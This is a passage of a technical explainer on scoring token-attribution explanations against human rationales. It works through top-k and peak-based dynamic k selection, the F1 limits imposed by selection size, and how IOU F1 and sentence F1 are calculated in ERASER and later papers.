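The positive-only rule usually fits human rationales best, because annotators mark evidence for a label. Suppose the first sentence of the film review mentions "a brilliant cast". "Brilliant" counts against the negative label, so it may have a large negative attribution. Ranking by absolute value could put it near the top, but an annotator looking for reasons to avoid the film would skip it. Absolute values make more sense for the plain gradient, because its sign shows which way the output would move if the embedding changed, not whether the word supported the label. All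 three conventions give the same result for attention weights, which are never negative.

Discarding negative scores makes k the maximum number of tokens selected. Two methods compared "at k = 25" may therefore select 25 and 12 tokens, and the smaller selection will tend to have higher precision and lower recall.

Ties matter most when an attribution contains many zeros. Suppose A's method had given its five words positive scores and the other 95 tokens exactly 0. With k = 25 and no rule about signs, 20 of the 95 tied tokens must be selected. Code that keeps tied tokens in text order takes all 20 from the first sentence, so F1 is 10/50, or 0.20. Choosing them at random adds about 4 marked tokens on average, for an F1 of about 0.37. Leaving out the zeros gives 0.33. Papers rarely report which of these methods they use.

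Ties can also arise during scoring. When ferret computes AUPRC with its positive-only option, it replaces each negative score with 0. All tokens that counted against the label then tie with each other and with tokens that had no effect.

### Reading k from the attribution

Kamp and colleagues wanted a rule that adapts to each text without using the answer key. Their 2023 paper treats the attribution as a sequence of numbers, in the order of the text, and looks for peaks. A token is a peak if

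- its score is higher than those of both immediate neighbours, and
- its score is higher than the average score in the text.

The peaks are the selection, and k is however many there are. This is what they call dynamic k. Take six tokens from the film review, and suppose the average score in the whole text is 0.01:

| the | jokes | are | painfully | unfunny | , |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.00 |

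The peaks are "jokes" and "unfunny". "Painfully" has twice the score of "jokes" but isn't a peak, because its neighbour "unfunny" scores higher. Top-k with k = 2 would select "painfully" and "unfunny". The idea behind the peak rule is that neighbouring high scores often belong to one signal, so one token can represent them.

To test it, Kamp and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, ten times on the 549,361 training pairs of e-SNLI, using different random seeds. They kept the model whose attributions differed least from those of the other nine. That model had a classification F1 of 0.89. They then computed six attributions for each test pair: the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, a version of each multiplied by the input embeddings, LIME and a version of SHAP. LIME and SHAP are called perturbation-based because they work by altering the text. At least three annotators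 had marked each test pair.

Their measure, agreement@k, compares m selections. The relevance r(w) of a token w is the share of selections that contain it:

r(w) = (number of selections containing w) / m

Agreement@k = (sum of r(w) over all tokens) / (number of tokens with r(w) > 0)

Tokens that no method selected don't count, so agreement about unimportant words can't raise the score. Suppose two methods select four tokens each and have two in common. The two shared tokens have a relevance of 1 and the other four have a relevance of 0.5, so the agreement is 4/6, or 0.67. For two selections, the lowest possible agreement is 0.5, and agreement equals (1 + IOU)/2, where IOU is the number of shared tokens divided by the number that appear in either selection. An agreement of 0.6 therefore corresponds to an IOU of only 0.2.

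For comparisons with people, a word's human score was the share of annotators who had marked it. Three annotators allow only four possible scores, so ties were common, and Kamp and colleagues broke them at random.

With fixed k, LIME and SHAP agreed with each other much more than any other pair, especially when k was small. Every pair that included Integrated Gradients or gradient-times-input was among those that agreed least. LIME and SHAP also agreed better with the annotators than the gradient-based methods did. Agreement generally rose with k, partly because large selections from a short text have to overlap.

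Kamp and colleagues report that the perturbation-based methods and the plain gradient lose their advantage with dynamic k, which mainly helps the two weakest methods. The table shows how much agreement increased for those two when dynamic k replaced a fixed k.

| Gain over fixed k of | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-times-input | +0.10 | +0.08 | +0.05 | +0.02 | +0.01 |
| Integrated Gradients | +0.01 | +0.04 | +0.02 | +0.01 | +0.00 |

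These are gains in agreement with other attribution methods, not with people. They are only 0.02 and 0.01 over k = 4, the average number of words that people marked, and there were none above k = 5. The paper claims only that dynamic k agrees with people about as well as setting k to the human average. That would still be useful for a dataset with no human marks, where the average is unknown.

"Disappears" also seems too strong for agreement between methods. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2024), a follow-up mostly about phrases, gives token-level results for the same peak rule. LIME and SHAP each reach an agreement of 0.78 with the method they agree with most, compared with 0.68 for the plain gradient, 0.60 for gradient-times-input and 0.59 for Integrated Gradients.

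In the follow-up, Kamp and colleagues also found a flaw in the peak rule. They shuffled the scores within each attribution, applied the rule to the shuffled copy, and measured its agreement with the original. Integrated Gradients had an agreement of 0.60 with its own shuffled scores, higher than with any of the other five methods. Gradient-times-input also did no better than its shuffled scores in some comparisons.

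Negative scores probably caused much of this. They lower the average, so small bumps in the attribution can count as peaks, and if the average is below zero, even a token with a negative score can. Kamp and colleagues therefore raised the threshold to the average of the positive scores alone. The number of selected tokens changed as follows.

| Method | Tokens selected, average of all scores as threshold | Tokens selected, average of positive scores as threshold |
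|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 4.54 | 3.34 |
| LIME | 5.34 | 3.56 |
| Plain gradient | 4.58 | 4.58 |
| Gradient-times-input | 6.83 | 3.51 |
| Integrated Gradients | 7.30 | 3.47 |
| Integrated Gradients times input | 5.68 | 3.83 |

With the corrected threshold, all six methods passed the shuffling test, and the two that had previously failed selected about half as many tokens as before. This suggests that some of the original gain came from selecting more tokens. The corrected threshold is therefore the better choice for dynamic k.

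The evidence is still narrow. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that they studied one model, one task and a limited set of attribution methods, partly because few datasets have token-level annotations from several people. The texts were also short, averaging 21 tokens, and the annotators had highlighted single words.

Kamp and colleagues also warn that isolated peaks may not reflect how people group words into phrases. The mismatch is severe for sentence-level rationales because two neighbouring tokens can't both be peaks. In the film review, the rule can select at most 13 of the 25 tokens in the marked sentence. Even if every peak in the review fell inside that sentence, recall would be at most 0.52 and F1 at most 26/38, or 0.68.

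## What happens when a few words are scored against whole sentences

The limit on the peak rule's recall is one case of a more general limit. An annotator who marks a whole sentence marks many tokens, while researchers usually keep only a few tokens from an attribution. The sizes of these two sets restrict the score, regardless of which tokens they contain.

### The limit on recall and F1

Suppose an annotator marked g tokens and an explainer selects k tokens, where k is no larger than g. Suppose also that the explainer makes no mistakes, so every token it selects is in the marked passage. There are then k true positives, no false positives and g − k false negatives:

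Precision = k / k = 1

Recall = k / g

F1 = 2k / (k + g)

The marked sentence in the film review has 25 tokens, which gives these limits:

| Tokens selected, all correct | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 15 | 0.60 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Explainer A is in the second row. Its F1 of 0.33 is the highest that any selection of five tokens can get.

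Solving the F1 formula for k gives k = g × F1 / (2 − F1). An F1 of 0.5 therefore requires selecting a third of the marked tokens, and an F1 of 0.8 requires two thirds, or 17 tokens in the film review. Only 11 of the sentence's 25 tokens are informative, because the other 14 are punctuation marks or words like "the", "is", "and" and "to". An explainer that selected exactly the 11 informative tokens would have an F1 of 22/36, or 0.61, while Explainer B has 0.60 despite its ten false positives.

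### Marking everything, or marking at random

An explainer that highlights the whole text explains nothing, but it has perfect recall. It has g true positives, n − g false positives (where n is the number of tokens in the text) and no false negatives, so its F1 is 2g / (n + g). Dividing the top and bottom by n gives a formula that depends only on the gold share, π = g/n:

F1 of marking everything = 2π / (1 + π)

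For the film review, π is 0.25 and the F1 is 0.50/1.25, or 0.40. This is higher than A's 0.33, although A made no mistakes.

Now suppose an explainer selects each token at random with probability q. On average it selects qn tokens, of which πqn are in the rationale. Its precision is about π whatever q is, and its recall is about q. Putting these into the F1 formula gives

F1 of marking at random = 2πq / (π + q)

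This always increases with q, because its derivative, 2π² / (π + q)², is positive. Random marking scores highest at q = 1, when every token is marked. In the film review, the formula gives 0.08 for a random 5% of the tokens, 0.25 for a random quarter, 0.33 for a random half and 0.40 for all of them. A's five words also score 0.33.

The result is known from the theory of classifiers. In *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*, Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved that a classifier with no information about which items are positive, which gives every item the same score, maximises its expected F1 by calling every item positive, whatever the share of true positives. They derive the formula above in different notation. They consider this behaviour undesirable because positive items are usually rare.

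A related result explains why padding a selection can raise its score. Suppose an explainer adds one token that has a probability p of being in the rationale. Its F1 was 2TP / (k + g), and its expected F1 is now (2TP + 2p) / (k + g + 1). The new value is higher whenever

p > F1 / 2

Lipton and colleagues derive the same threshold for classifiers whose scores are accurate probabilities. Such a classifier maximises F1 by labelling an item positive when its probability is at least half of the best achievable F1.

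Half of A's F1 is 0.17. Of the 95 tokens A left out, 20 are in the marked sentence, so a token picked at random from them has a 0.21 probability of being marked. Adding random tokens to A's highlights would therefore raise its expected score, though it would make the highlights worse for readers. Adding random tokens to B's highlights would lower its expected score, because half of B's F1 is 0.30 and only 10 of the 75 tokens it left out are marked, a probability of 0.13.

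### When a faultless explainer loses

A faultless explainer beats marking everything if

2k / (k + g) > 2π / (1 + π)

Multiplying out and cancelling leaves a simple condition:

k > πg

In the film review, πg is 0.25 × 25, or 6.25, so a faultless explainer needs at least 7 tokens to meet the condition. Its F1 is 12/31, or 0.39, with 6 tokens and 14/32, or 0.44, with 7. Since g is πn, the explainer must select more than π² of the text, which is 6.25% here.

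The table applies the formulas to five of the ERASER datasets, using a text of average length and average gold share from each.

| Dataset | Marked tokens | F1 of marking everything | F1 of five correct tokens | Correct tokens needed to beat marking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 64 | 0.03 | 0.14 | 1 |
| BoolQ | 238 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 16 |
| Movie reviews | 72 | 0.17 | 0.13 | 7 |
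| MultiRC | 53 | 0.30 | 0.17 | 10 |
| FEVER | 65 | 0.33 | 0.14 | 14 |

In four of the five datasets, marking five correct tokens gives a lower F1 than marking every token. The exception is Evidence Inference, where the articles are so long that marking every token scores very low. Even there, five correct tokens only reach an F1 of 0.14, so a longer text lowers the score for marking everything without raising the limit for five tokens. The problem can also arise without sentence-level marking. Annotators marked phrases in the film reviews, but the many phrases in one review add up to a large target.

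### The same highlights against four key words

Suppose another annotator marks only four key words in the film review: "tedious", "mess", "unfunny" and "bored". Both explainers selected all four. A also selected "painfully", and B selected 21 other tokens.

| Gold mask | Explainer | Precision | Recall | F1 | Highest F1 possible for these sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole sentence (25 tokens) | A | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
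| Whole sentence (25 tokens) | B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Four key words | A | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Four key words | B | 0.16 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The ranking reverses. A rises from 0.33 to 0.89 and B falls from 0.60 to 0.28, although the classifier, attributions and highlights are unchanged.

The last column shows how much of this comes from size alone. A selection larger than the rationale must contain false positives, so its F1 is limited too. The highest possible F1 is 2 × min(k, g) / (k + g), where k and g are the sizes of the selection and the rationale. Three of the four scores in the table are at this maximum. Only B's score against the whole sentence could have been higher with a better choice of words.

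Scoring against the sentence mask favors covering the passage and counts every token in it equally. Five tokens such as "the", "is", "a", "by" and "to" from the marked sentence would get the same precision, recall and F1 as A's five. Four of B's true positives are "is", "a", "are" and "was". If B stopped highlighting them, its F1 would fall from 0.60 to 22/46, or 0.48, though most readers would probably prefer the shorter highlight.

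The key-word mask rewards picking out only the most telling words. That suits A, but such strictness can be just as arbitrary. The mask counts "painfully" as a mistake, and would also count "enough to leave" as one, although it makes "bored" much stronger. Whether A or B is better therefore depends on whether the highlights are meant to help someone find the relevant passage or show which words tipped the decision.

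### Precision at a stated share of the text

BeerAdvocate beer reviews have been the main test data for this problem because their labels cover whole sentences. These labels record each sentence's topic, not the reason for a rating. Most of the models tested on the reviews select words instead of scoring every word, but precision, recall and F1 are calculated the same way.

*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* acknowledges the mismatch in its introduction, noting that its model selects words rather than complete sentences. In this model, a generator selects some of the words, and an encoder predicts the rating from those words alone. Training penalises the number of selected words and the number of switches between selected and unselected ones, which favours a few short runs of text. A stronger penalty gives a smaller selection.

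The paper reported precision and the percentage of words selected, but not recall or F1. It kept that percentage similar across the methods it compared. Two later papers did the same.

Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019) matched the amount of selected text more exactly in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*. They gave their model, HardKuma, a target percentage during training, and it selected that percentage, so they didn't have to try out penalties until the selection had the right size. In *Multi-Dimensional Explanation of Target Variables from Documents*, Antognini, Musat and Faltings (2019) trained one model, the Multi-Target Masker, to explain the ratings of all aspects together. They also matched the amount of selected text "for a fair comparison".

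| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier on words and word pairs (2016) | 38.3% at 13% | 21.6% at 7% | 24.9% at 7% |
| Attention (2016) | 80.6% at 13% | 88.4% at 7% | 65.3% at 7% |
| Generator and encoder (2016) | 96.3% at 14% | 95.1% at 7% | 80.2% at 7% |
| HardKuma (2019) | 98.1% at 13% | 96.8% at 7% | 89.8% at 7% |
| Multi-Target Masker (2019) | 96.7% at 14% | 96.6% at 7% | 81.7% at 7% |
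| Sparse attention (2019) | 74.5% at 4% | 87.0% at 4% | 42.8% at 5% |

Each cell gives precision, then the percentage of words selected. HardKuma's clearest gain is on palate, where its precision is 9.6 percentage points higher than the 2016 model's, with both selecting 7% of words. The comparison on look is slightly uneven because HardKuma selected 13% of words and the 2016 model 14%. Bastings and colleagues' own version of the 2016 model also selected 13% and reached 94.8% precision, 3.3 points below HardKuma.

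The last row isn't matched. Sparse attention, which sets most attention weights to exactly zero, selected only 4% or 5% of the words. But selecting fewer words usually makes high precision easier to reach, so its low precision on palate is probably a real weakness.

The Multi-Target Masker scores well below HardKuma on palate, but it was trained on more difficult data. Antognini and colleagues kept reviews whose aspect ratings were strongly correlated (71.8% on average), whereas the 2016 model was trained on reviews chosen to have less correlated ratings. Matching the models' selection sizes does not correct for this difference in training data.

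### Adding recall and F1

Later papers added recall and F1, which made the size of the selection much more important. Antognini and Faltings (2021), in *Rationalization through Concepts*, tested methods that select a run of text with a fixed length, once with 20 words and once with 10. Their own model, ConRAT, learns only from a beer's overall rating and finds several runs, which they match to the five aspects. InvRAT is a competitor designed to ignore misleading correlations, and RNP is the generator-and-encoder approach from 2016. These are the averages over the five aspects, in per cent:

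| Method | Precision, 20 words | Recall, 20 words | F1, 20 words | Precision, 10 words | Recall, 10 words | F1, 10 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConRAT | 50.0 | 42.0 | 44.9 | 48.1 | 20.1 | 28.0 |
| InvRAT | 41.8 | 31.1 | 34.8 | 47.1 | 17.8 | 25.5 |
| RNP | 30.7 | 22.1 | 24.9 | 41.3 | 16.6 | 23.2 |

When the models select 10 words instead of 20, InvRAT's precision rises by 5.3 points and its F1 falls by 9.3. ConRAT's precision hardly changes, but it loses more than a third of its F1. Someone who looked only at F1 might conclude that both models had become much worse at finding the right passage.

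Precision is far lower here than in the earlier table, mainly because the task is harder. Antognini and Faltings included all five aspects and didn't filter out reviews with correlated ratings.

Jiang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *MARE*, put the share of selected tokens in a column of its own, next to precision, recall and F1. Their model, also called MARE, is based on BERT and explains several aspects at once. They tested it at two levels, one close to the gold share and one lower. Most of the figures for competing models come from the paper on YOFO, an earlier model by the same team. These are the results for look, in per cent:

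| Method | Selected | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNP | 18.7 | 72.0 | 72.7 | 72.3 |
| RNP | 11.9 | 72.0 | 46.1 | 56.2 |
| YOFO | 18.1 | 91.3 | 87.1 | 89.2 |
| YOFO | 13.1 | 97.1 | 66.9 | 79.2 |
| MARE | 17.3 | 95.4 | 89.7 | 92.5 |
| MARE | 13.8 | 98.7 | 74.0 | 84.6 |

RNP has the same precision in both rows, but its F1 differs by 16 points. MARE's precision improves with the smaller selection, but its F1 drops by almost 8 points.

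The selected share makes it possible to work out what the table leaves out. Precision times k and recall times g are both the number of true positives, so

Recall = precision × selected share / gold share

This holds when a paper sums the counts over all texts before calculating the scores. RNP's first row then gives a gold share of 72.0 × 18.7 / 72.7, or about 18.5%, and its second row gives almost the same share. The same calculation gives about 15.6% for smell and 12.4% for palate.

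These shares can be used to estimate the recall that the 2016 paper didn't report. Its model selected 7% of the words for smell with 95.1% precision, so its recall was about 43% and its F1 about 0.59. That is close to the maximum, since even a perfect selection of that size would have an F1 of only 14/22.6, or 0.62. These are rough estimates, because the percentages are rounded and the sets of test reviews may differ slightly.

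### Why equal shares make a fairer comparison

If every method selects k tokens from a text, k and g are fixed, and precision, recall and F1 depend only on the number of true positives. All three scores then rank the methods in the same order, and no method can gain by selecting more text.

A test by Antognini and Faltings on Amazon electronics reviews also shows this. Their rationales were the first 50 tokens after "pros:" or "cons:", and each method selected a run of 30 tokens. Recall was about 0.58 times precision for every method, so adding recall and F1 to the results didn't change the ranking. The best F1 was 41.3%, and the highest possible F1 for a 30-token run was 75%.

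Recall corrected for this limit is the same as precision. When a selection of k tokens is smaller than the rationale, its recall can be at most k/g, and dividing TP/g by k/g gives TP/k, which is precision. For these selections, recall therefore only adds information about how much text a method selected, which is simpler to report directly.

Even small differences in how much text models select can change their ranking. In the lower-share results for "look" in *MARE*, the CAR model has higher precision than the MGR model (76.2% against 75.2%). But MGR, which selected 13.2% of the text compared with CAR's 11.9%, has the higher F1 (62.6% against 59.9%).

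Selection size also accounts for part of *MARE*'s headline result, a 5.4-point improvement in F1 over YOFO on the look aspect in the lower-share test. MARE selected 13.8% of the tokens there and YOFO 13.1%. If YOFO had selected 13.8% at the same precision, its recall would have been about 70.5% and its F1 about 81.7%, which would have closed nearly half the gap. MARE would still have been ahead, and its precision is higher too, but the 5.4-point gap overstates how much better it chooses words.

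### What equal shares still hide

A comparison at one share of selected text can't show which method is better at another, so it helps to report several shares. In the film review, A's ranking is better at 5 tokens and B's at 25, and both comparisons are matched. The order also reverses with real models. On smell, ConRAT's F1 is well ahead of RNP's with 20 words (33.6% against 21.5%) but slightly behind with 10 (22.7% against 24.0%). *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* plotted precision against the amount of selected text for look, and Antognini and colleagues plotted precision, recall and F1 for five aspects. As their model selected more text, precision fell, fastest for palate, while recall rose.

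An average share also doesn't show how much a model selects in each text. If the reviews are equally long, a model that selects 12% of every review has the same average as one that selects nothing in half of them and 24% in the rest. MARE, for example, has no fixed share once trained and can select nothing for an aspect that a review doesn't mention. This is sensible, but the average doesn't show whether a model selected nothing because there was no evidence or because it missed the evidence.

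The score also does not depend on which words a method selects within a sentence that annotators marked, so "hop" and "smell" count as much as "excellent" and "enticing". Models trained to select continuous runs of words will include words like "a" and "with", and each of these counts as correct.

To check whether the selected words conveyed the opinion as well as the topic, Antognini and Faltings showed crowd workers only those words and asked them to guess the aspect and whether the opinion was positive or negative. Random guessing would get both right 10% of the time. ConRAT did best and InvRAT came second, the same order as for average sentence-level F1. Unlike sentence-level precision, though, this test could have detected a model that selected "the smell was" and left out "excellent".

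When a paper doesn't report the share of text a model selected, readers can't tell how much of a drop in precision comes from worse choices and how much from longer selections. HardKuma's precision on palate is 89.8% in the paper that introduced it but 45.4% in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, where its recall is 73.0%. The large gap between recall and precision suggests that HardKuma selected much more text than was marked, but the results table doesn't give the share. Differences in training may also have contributed to the drop.

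### Are whole sentences a reasonable standard?

There are good reasons to keep sentence-level marks. They take less work, since the annotator makes one decision per sentence instead of one per word. They can also be very consistent, as the beer labels were. Deciding where evidence starts and ends within a sentence takes longer and gives annotators more to disagree about.

Sentences also keep words in context. One of the beer reviews in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions* describes the foam left on the glass as "not too shabby". Someone who saw only "shabby" would think the reviewer disliked the foam.

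Most importantly, precision remains meaningful. If the marks are complete, a selected word outside the marked sentence is a mistake, however finely the sentence itself could have been marked. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* tests this by making a model fail on purpose. Before the main training, the part of RNP that predicts the rating was trained on only the first sentence of each review. That sentence is usually about the beer's look, so it is almost never the right one for smell.

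| Rounds of practice on the first sentence | Reviews where RNP selected the first sentence | Precision on smell |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5% | 68.5% |
| 15 | 31.2% | 54.5% |
| 20 | 80.5% | 10.8% |

Precision dropped as the failure got worse, so the sentence-level labels were detailed enough to reveal it. The failure was especially easy to detect because RNP selected whole sentences in this experiment, but selecting a few words from the wrong sentence would lower precision in the same way.

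The objection is much stronger for recall and F1, which fall when an explainer leaves out words that the annotator never judged one by one, and many of those words don't matter. Bastings and colleagues have evidence of this from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, where people had rated the sentiment of individual words. HardKuma classified the sentences about as well with 40% of the words as an ordinary model did with all of them. When it selected only about 24%, a large share of the words it dropped were neutral. Each of those neutral words would count as a false negative against a mask that covers the whole sentence.

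Sentence-level marks are therefore a reasonable standard for precision, provided the paper states how much text each method selected. For F1, readers also need the highest score possible for that amount of text and the score for marking everything. In the film review, A's F1 of 0.33 is the highest possible for the amount of text it selected, and marking everything scores 0.40. Without these two reference scores, readers could think A had selected the wrong words.

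## Scoring phrases and sentences instead of tokens

Researchers can also score in larger units to deal with the mismatch between a few highlighted words and a whole marked sentence. They can match runs of tokens with marked passages, combine token scores into sentence scores, or check only whether the highest-scoring token falls in a marked passage. These measures can rank the same two explainers differently, and some measures with the same name calculate different things.

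### IOU F1

The strictest way to compare spans would be to require an exact match. DeYoung and colleagues thought this too harsh for ERASER because one extra token destroys an exact match but usually not the meaning. They instead borrowed intersection over union (IOU) from computer vision:

IOU = tokens in both spans / tokens in either span

A predicted span counts as a match if its IOU with any marked passage is above 0.5. F1 then counts spans instead of tokens:

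IOU F1 = 2 × matches / (predicted spans + marked passages)

If an explainer selects single tokens, the evaluator first has to join neighbouring ones into runs.

The marked passage in the film review is the third sentence, which has 25 tokens. Suppose an explainer selects 12 of them, "The plot is a tedious mess, the jokes are painfully unfunny". The IOU is 12/25, or 0.48, and the IOU F1 is 0. If the explainer also selects the comma after "unfunny", the IOU is 13/25, or 0.52, and the IOU F1 is 1. Token F1 rises only from 0.65 to 0.68.

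Five isolated tokens from the sentence would each have an IOU of 0.04 and score zero. Explainer A selects the pairs "tedious mess" and "painfully unfunny", each with an IOU of 0.08, but its IOU F1 is still 0. Explainer B's IOU F1 is also 0, because its longest run in the sentence, "plot is a tedious mess", has an IOU of only 0.20. Selections made with dynamic k never include neighbouring tokens, so they can match only single-token passages.

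IOU F1 does have one clear advantage over token F1, because an explainer can't get a good score just by selecting more text. Marking the whole review gives one span with an IOU of 25/100, which also scores zero but has a token F1 of 0.40.

The measure makes more sense when people mark phrases. The majority vote of the three annotators produced three passages: "tedious mess", "painfully unfunny" and "bored enough to leave". A matches the first two exactly, but its third span, "bored", has an IOU of only 0.25 with the third passage, too low to count as a match. With two matches among three predicted spans and three marked passages, A's precision and recall are both 2/3, so its IOU F1 is 0.67.

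B's best run is "jokes are painfully unfunny", which has an IOU of exactly 0.5 with "painfully unfunny". Under ERASER's rule this isn't a match, so B scores zero. If the rule were "at least 0.5", B would have one match.

The strict inequality also prevents double counting. If a predicted span has an IOU above 0.5 with a marked passage, more than half of the span's tokens lie in that passage, so the span can't match a second, separate passage. Likewise, a marked passage can't match two separate predicted spans. If an IOU of exactly 0.5 counted as a match, a four-token span could cover two adjacent two-token passages and match both.

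### Different calculations under the same name

Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Model Interpretability and Rationale Extraction by Input Mask Optimization*, follow ERASER's approach but start from the annotated spans. They count an annotated span as found if some predicted span has an IOU above 0.5 with it. Because matches are one to one, this gives the same number of matches as ERASER's method.

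Two common libraries do something else. The function for IOU in ferret compares the complete selection with the complete gold mask. It doesn't form spans, apply a threshold or compute an F1, and it gives 5/25, or 0.20, for A and 15/35, or 0.43, for B. *The Effect of Model Size on LLM Post-hoc Explainability via LIME* uses the same formula. For a single text, this overlap contains no information beyond token F1, since

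Token F1 = 2 × IOU / (1 + IOU)

The EvalxNLP documentation describes a third calculation. It also compares the complete selection with the complete mask, but counts a text as a match if the overlap is at least 0.5. "IOU-F1" is the share of texts that match, which by the formula above are those with a token F1 of at least two thirds. Thirteen correct tokens scattered across the marked sentence would pass this test but fail ERASER's.

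The published results from that library may not use the documented calculation either. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) compares eight attribution methods on the film reviews. Token F1 ranges from 0.293 to 0.316 and IOU F1 from 0.185 to 0.206, and the methods rank in the same order on both. One method has a token F1 of 0.295, which corresponds to an overlap of 0.173, close to its reported IOU F1 of 0.187. The IOU F1 values therefore look more like average overlaps than shares of texts that passed a threshold. It isn't safe to compare them with IOU F1 from ERASER without checking the code.

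### Results on real models

DeYoung and colleagues published the first ERASER results in 2020, using models that select text themselves. One was RNP, which they trained with and without human rationales. The others were pipelines that pick a sentence and then use it to classify the text.

| Model | Film reviews: IOU F1 | Film reviews: token F1 | FEVER: IOU F1 | FEVER: token F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
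| RNP, trained with human rationales | 0.124 | 0.285 | 0.218 | 0.234 |
| RNP, trained without them | 0.012 | 0.322 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Simple pipeline | 0.063 | 0.139 | 0.540 | 0.523 |
| BERT pipeline | 0.075 | 0.145 | 0.835 | 0.812 |

On the film reviews, RNP trained without human rationales has a higher token F1 than RNP trained with them, but only a tenth of the IOU F1. Training on human rationales evidently made the model select passages more like those that people mark, an improvement that token F1 doesn't show.

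The token F1 of 0.322 may also be little or no better than the score for marking every token. That score would be about 0.32 if the test reviews have the same gold share as the exhaustively marked validation reviews, 19.10%, and 0.48 if the share is 31.4%, the figure Brinner and Zarrieß give for the exhaustive marks. The model could have selected far too much text and still received this F1, but the results don't include the share it selected.

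The pipelines have nearly equal scores on both measures for FEVER, where people marked sentences. They score poorly on both for the film reviews. An average sentence there has about 21 tokens, so a pipeline that picks the right sentence still can't match a marked phrase of ten tokens or fewer. DeYoung and colleagues suggest that RNP's advantage over the BERT pipeline may come from the amount of text each model can select, since the pipeline can select only whole sentences.

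The measures still diverge in more recent results. Brinner and Zarrieß explained a BERT classifier on the exhaustively marked film reviews using their own method, MaRC, and several established methods. MaRC searches for a mask that keeps the evidence for the label and hides the rest, and it favours masks that give neighbouring words similar values. For every method, a separate model predicted what percentage of the words to select.

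| Method | Token F1 | IOU F1 |
|---|---|---|
| MaRC | 0.473 | 0.163 |
| MaRC without the term for smoothness | 0.447 | 0.091 |
| Occlusion | 0.432 | 0.125 |
| LIME | 0.436 | 0.076 |
| Integrated Gradients, better of two versions on each score | 0.431 | 0.071 |
| Plain gradient, first version | 0.435 | 0.040 |
| Plain gradient, second version | 0.425 | 0.076 |

Removing the smoothness term cuts MaRC's IOU F1 by 44% but its token F1 by only 5%. The two versions of the plain gradient also rank in opposite order on the two metrics. IOU F1 therefore depends strongly on whether an explanation comes in continuous runs, which MaRC is designed to produce. Rewarding continuous runs is useful if people will read the highlights, but a high IOU F1 doesn't show that the classifier relied on whole runs.

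*Disagreeing Rationales* reports similar token F1 scores for two versions of the same hate-speech model, 0.504 and 0.534, but very different IOU F1 scores, 0.141 and 0.495. The lower-scoring version learned from majority-vote rationales, and the other learned from the union of the annotators' marks. The two measures are strongly correlated across all the models in the study, so such large gaps aren't typical, but one score still can't safely replace the other when comparing two particular models.

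### Combining token scores into sentence scores

When people mark whole sentences, the evaluator can score sentences directly and avoid the threshold on overlap. Each sentence gets a single score, and the evaluator selects the highest-scoring sentences and computes precision, recall and F1 over sentences. But a token attribution only scores tokens, so the evaluator has to decide how to combine the token scores into a score for each sentence.

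Consider a text with three sentences:

| Sentence | Token scores | Sum | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40 tokens at 0.02 | **0.80** | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Second | 10 tokens: one at 0.50, the rest at 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | **0.50** |
| Third | 4 tokens at 0.10 | 0.40 | **0.10** | 0.10 |

Summing the token attributions selects the first sentence, taking their maximum selects the second, and taking their mean selects the third. If the annotator marked only one of these sentences, the same attributions have a sentence F1 of 1 under one rule and 0 under the other two.

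Summing token scores suits methods like Integrated Gradients, as it does for subtokens, but it favours long sentences, and positive and negative scores can cancel out. The mean corrects for length but dilutes the score of a single decisive word. The maximum keeps that word's score and ignores the rest, so one noisy score can decide the result. Kamp and colleagues doubt that adding up scores within phrases makes sense, because attribution methods differ in the kinds of words they score highly. The same concern applies to sentences.

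For the film review, suppose every selected token counts as 1 and every other token as 0. The third sentence then gets 5 points from A and 15 from B, the highest total from each explainer. All four sentences have 25 tokens, so the sum and the mean give the same ranking. If the evaluator selects only the top sentence, both explainers have a sentence F1 of 1, although their token F1 scores are 0.33 and 0.60. Sentence scoring no longer lowers A's score for leaving out "the", but it also ignores B's ten stray tokens.

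### Sentence F1 in practice

Some models produce sentence scores without any token attribution. Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych (2020), in *Why do you think that?*, split each text into sentences and used BERT to predict the label from each one separately. During training, the model learned to give high confidence to sentences that led to the right label. It then used the sentence with the highest confidence for its prediction and as its rationale. They chose sentence-level scores so that sentence length would not affect the result.

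Glockner and colleagues also changed how texts with several rationales are scored. One FEVER claim is that Joan Crawford had four marriages. One sentence in the article states that she married four times, and the next describes how her first three marriages and her last one ended. Either sentence is enough to support the claim. If the gold mask combines both, a model that selects one has a recall of 0.5 and an F1 of 0.67. Glockner and colleagues instead compare the selection with whichever rationale it resembles most, which gives a recall and F1 of 1. This score is fairer if the model only needs to find sufficient evidence, but it doesn't measure whether the model found all the evidence.

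Glockner and colleagues also scored ERASER's BERT pipeline. Its classification results are the same in both papers, so the scores for its rationales show how much depends on the measure:

| Dataset | Token F1 in ERASER | IOU F1 in ERASER | Sentence F1 against the closest rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 0.412 | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| FEVER | 0.812 | 0.835 | 0.880 |
| Film reviews | 0.145 | 0.075 | 0.717 |

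In MultiRC, each question has one rationale and people marked whole sentences, so the measures agree. For the film reviews, Glockner and colleagues converted marked phrases into marked sentences, and the pipeline needed to find only one of about nine rationales per review. The pipeline's score on the reviews is almost five times its token F1.

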